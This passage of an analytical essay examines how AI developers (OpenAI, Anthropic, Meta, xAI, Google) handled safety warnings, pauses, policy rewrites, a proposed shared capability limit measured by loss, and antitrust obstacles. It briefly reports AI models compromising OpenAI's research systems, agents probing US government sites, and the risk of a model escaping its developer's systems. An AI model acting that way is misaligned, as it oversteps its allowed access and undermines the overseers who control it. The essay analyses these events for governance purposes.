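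Zuckerberg seems to have thought the proposed limits on Meta's AI companions were too strict. Past spending has little to do with this case, because the companions were new when staff objected and Meta could have restricted them for teenagers at little cost for a company of its size.

### Grok's images

In late December 2025 xAI made it easy for people on X, Elon Musk's social network, to edit other people's photographs with its chatbot, Grok. Users soon produced sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

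Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office criticised it for turning an unlawful ability into a premium service. Five days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had begun investigating, the company said it would stop all users from editing real people into revealing clothes. But when Reuters journalists tested Grok in the following weeks, it complied with 45 of their first 55 requests for sexualised pictures, including many in which they had told it the person did not consent.

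CNN reported that Musk had complained for some time that Grok was too restricted, and that several members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. No director or investor is known to have objected. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, during the scandal, although its investors had presumably agreed terms earlier.

### Google's quieter cases

Google has no publicly known pause comparable to OpenAI's. The closest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025. The following month, it disclosed that the model had passed an "alert threshold" for hacking ability, an early sign that a later version might become dangerous. Google kept the model on sale, tested it more often and brought forward its work on safeguards, as its policy called for.

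People had been using Google's model for weeks before the company published anything about its safety tests. In August 2025, about 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking an international pledge to be open about such tests. Google replied that it had kept its commitments.

Google can act quickly when it has little to lose. In November 2025, it removed its small model Gemma from a website for developers almost immediately after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a criminal allegation about her. Programmers could still use Gemma in other ways.

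### Who paid, and for how long

The table leaves out Gemma. In none of these cases is a board or trust known to have ordered the response.

| Case | Who decided | Known cost | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI open-weight model, 2025 | Altman announced it | A later launch | About three weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | Delayed research; 20% extra computing where monitored | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer |
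| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | One training run abandoned | 11 days at most |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Anthropic's management | Lost sales; up to $100 million of free use | No general release planned |
| Meta, AI characters | Zuckerberg, by staff accounts | Teenage users | Until a new version is ready |
| xAI, Grok images | xAI, under Musk | Blocked in two countries; investigations | Permanent rule, unevenly enforced |
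| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | More testing | No pause |

A full pause has never lasted more than a few weeks. Lasting changes are narrower. They affect who can use a model, what it will do or how the company trains it, and the rest of the business can continue. OpenAI's offline training and monitoring system may well prevent more harm than the pauses that led to them. If so, the length of a pause is a poor measure of how seriously a company took a warning.

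OpenAI and Anthropic bore most of the burden of responding before release, while Meta and xAI acted after their products had reached the public, and mostly after publicity had made inaction damaging to them. The type of danger may explain some of this difference. A model that can break into computer networks threatens its own developer as well as everyone else, and OpenAI's research systems were among the first that its models compromised. The harm from a badly restricted chatbot falls almost entirely on children and the women in edited photographs. A self-interested company would therefore take more care with a model that can break into networks, whoever controlled the company.

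The evidence also depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI published its incidents and its responses, but a company that received the same warnings and kept quiet would not appear in the table. The record therefore probably makes the more open companies look more accident-prone than they are, and the industry look more responsive than it is.

### Moving the threshold

Most of these companies set conditions for halting development before they had any models that met them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists such conditions as a common feature of these policies. Companies have since rewritten several of the conditions, often as a model approached them. NASA managers similarly changed their standards for the space shuttle's seals, though they seldom had to put the changes in writing.

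In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made a small change to its safety policy. The model was the first to need the company's third level of protection, which includes security against people trying to steal it. The revised policy no longer required protection at that level against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with special access and the skill to misuse it. Anthropic may have relaxed the standard because it was about to have to meet it. Or it may have discovered that the requirement was impractical only when engineers tried to implement it, and decided that the most likely thieves were outsiders. The timing is consistent with both explanations, but it would have been more reassuring if Anthropic had announced the problem months earlier, before a release depended on it.

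Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The third version of its policy dropped that promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the old rule, it will publish a risk report every few months and a list of safety goals that outsiders can judge it against.

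Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. This looks like rationalisation, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The difference was that the promise was becoming expensive to keep. The new condition is also easy to escape. If two companies are level and each believes the other is slightly ahead, neither has to slow down, however dangerous both think the technology is.

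One argument that Anthropic was learning is that it had made the promise partly to persuade other companies and governments to adopt the same rule, and by 2026 it could see that they hadn't. Tests had also turned out to be less conclusive than it expected. They often couldn't establish that a model was either safe or dangerous, so a rule that assumed a clear answer worked badly. Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, saw some sense in the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too gradually for any single moment to set off an alarm.

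Both readings are probably partly right. Under the policy, the board approves such changes after consulting the trust, so this is one decision in which the trustees, as guardians of the mission, had a formal role. The company dropped the promise, whatever advice they gave.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had barred further development of any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. OpenAI describes the newer rule as requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Both versions took safeguards into account, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But "sufficiently" gives the company's leaders more room for judgement. They used it a year later on Astra, a model they wanted to sell, though Astra might have passed the old test too.

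The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is sound up to a point, because withholding a dangerous tool prevents less harm if criminals can already get a similar one elsewhere. But the provision also lets the least careful company set the standard for the others. Five companies could each truthfully say that their own release added little to the danger, even if together they had created most of it.

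Since August 2026, OpenAI has mostly been tightening its rules. It has extended its monitoring, taken training offline and begun another rewrite of the framework, much of which dates from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. This is harder to explain as rationalisation, because the measures are a burden on the company. But OpenAI tightened its rules after incidents had become public and brought intense pressure, and it had loosened them when a limit was about to constrain it. A company that was only learning would presumably tighten some rules before an embarrassment and loosen some when it had nothing to gain.

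### Can one company slow down alone?

Anthropic's February policy gives the standard argument for not pausing alone. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do useful safety research, which could make the world less safe.

This cannot be true of every pause, because OpenAI stopped twice without an agreement and was still one of the leading companies afterwards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They may be right, but a two-week pause wastes little equipment. Chips with a six-year life lose about 0.6% of it in two weeks, or $64 million for every $10 billion of chips, if they stand idle. OpenAI could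 have used its chips to serve customers instead. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra was so high that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The larger loss is probably the lead OpenAI gave up, which is worth more the longer a pause lasts, and fixed contracts make a long pause even more expensive.

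The argument is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a company's model might escape from its research systems, pausing to repair them removes that danger, whatever rivals do. The September halt addressed a danger of this kind. But if society needs more time to prepare for AI of a certain ability, one company's pause provides only the time it takes the next company to catch up.

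Whether a company reduces the overall risk by pausing alone depends on what its competitors do. Suppose one company's model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in the coming year, and a rival's has a 3% chance. If the first company pauses, it removes about two percentage points of risk, so pausing reduces the overall risk unless customers and researchers who move to the rival raise its risk from 3% to more than about 5%. Companies that refuse to pause alone rarely estimate how much a pause would raise their rivals' risk.

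In an essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it had no real choice. He also objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to encourage good practice, because this pushes everyone else to go faster.

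### A common limit

At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Two months later his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

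Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, often called the loss, and a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki expects models to develop important new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what those abilities will be.

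The measure is attractive as a stopping rule because a company can forecast it before training a model, and so can agree to a limit before knowing which product the limit will delay. But Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, which makes their results hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. One company splits the passage into 1,000 pieces and reports a loss of 0.70 per piece, while the other splits it into 1,300 and reports 0.54. The second company would appear to have gone far past the limit, even though its model is no better. Anthropic uses smaller pieces than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters in an agreed text would fix this particular problem.

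Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November and added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't.

Anthropic replied four days later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the company's own loss figures, which AI developers rarely disclose, and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it describes a model after the first stage of training and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of what makes them useful and dangerous. He also argues that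 companies could manipulate the figure, and that a limit on it would encourage them to shift effort to reinforcement learning. By then OpenAI had already had to pause its reinforcement learning twice.

The exchange is still a good sign. Two companies competing for the same customers published sensitive figures within two weeks of each other and disagreed about details instead of about whether to have a limit. However, neither has accepted a limit. Accepting the proposal would be a much bigger commitment than anything in the table, since a limit that depends on a scientific milestone could last for years. Outside checks would matter too. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give evaluators from several independent organisations the kind of access its own risk staff have. If OpenAI did the same, each company would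 have some reason to believe the other.

### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could easily be one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that an industry could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

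In September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. TechSpot links the case to Altman's endorsement of Amodei's call for a slowdown. If public statements alone were enough to prove this, companies could hardly discuss the subject, but a signed agreement to cap their models would give the plaintiffs a much stronger case.

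Companies are free to slow down independently. Kaplan describes the proposal as one that each developer could adopt individually, which is safer legally but weaker in practice, because a company that has made its rivals no promise can change its mind. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman has said that the work need not wait for one. Sharing test methods or incident reports probably carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a limit, so antitrust law is a better excuse for lacking a joint cap than for refusing all cooperation.

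A law would avoid the problem, because companies can obey a legal limit without making an agreement with their competitors. Both companies say they want one. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the companies combined with government measures that change their incentives. But in September, a day after OpenAI announced its second pause, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported President Trump's view that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he intended to keep it there.
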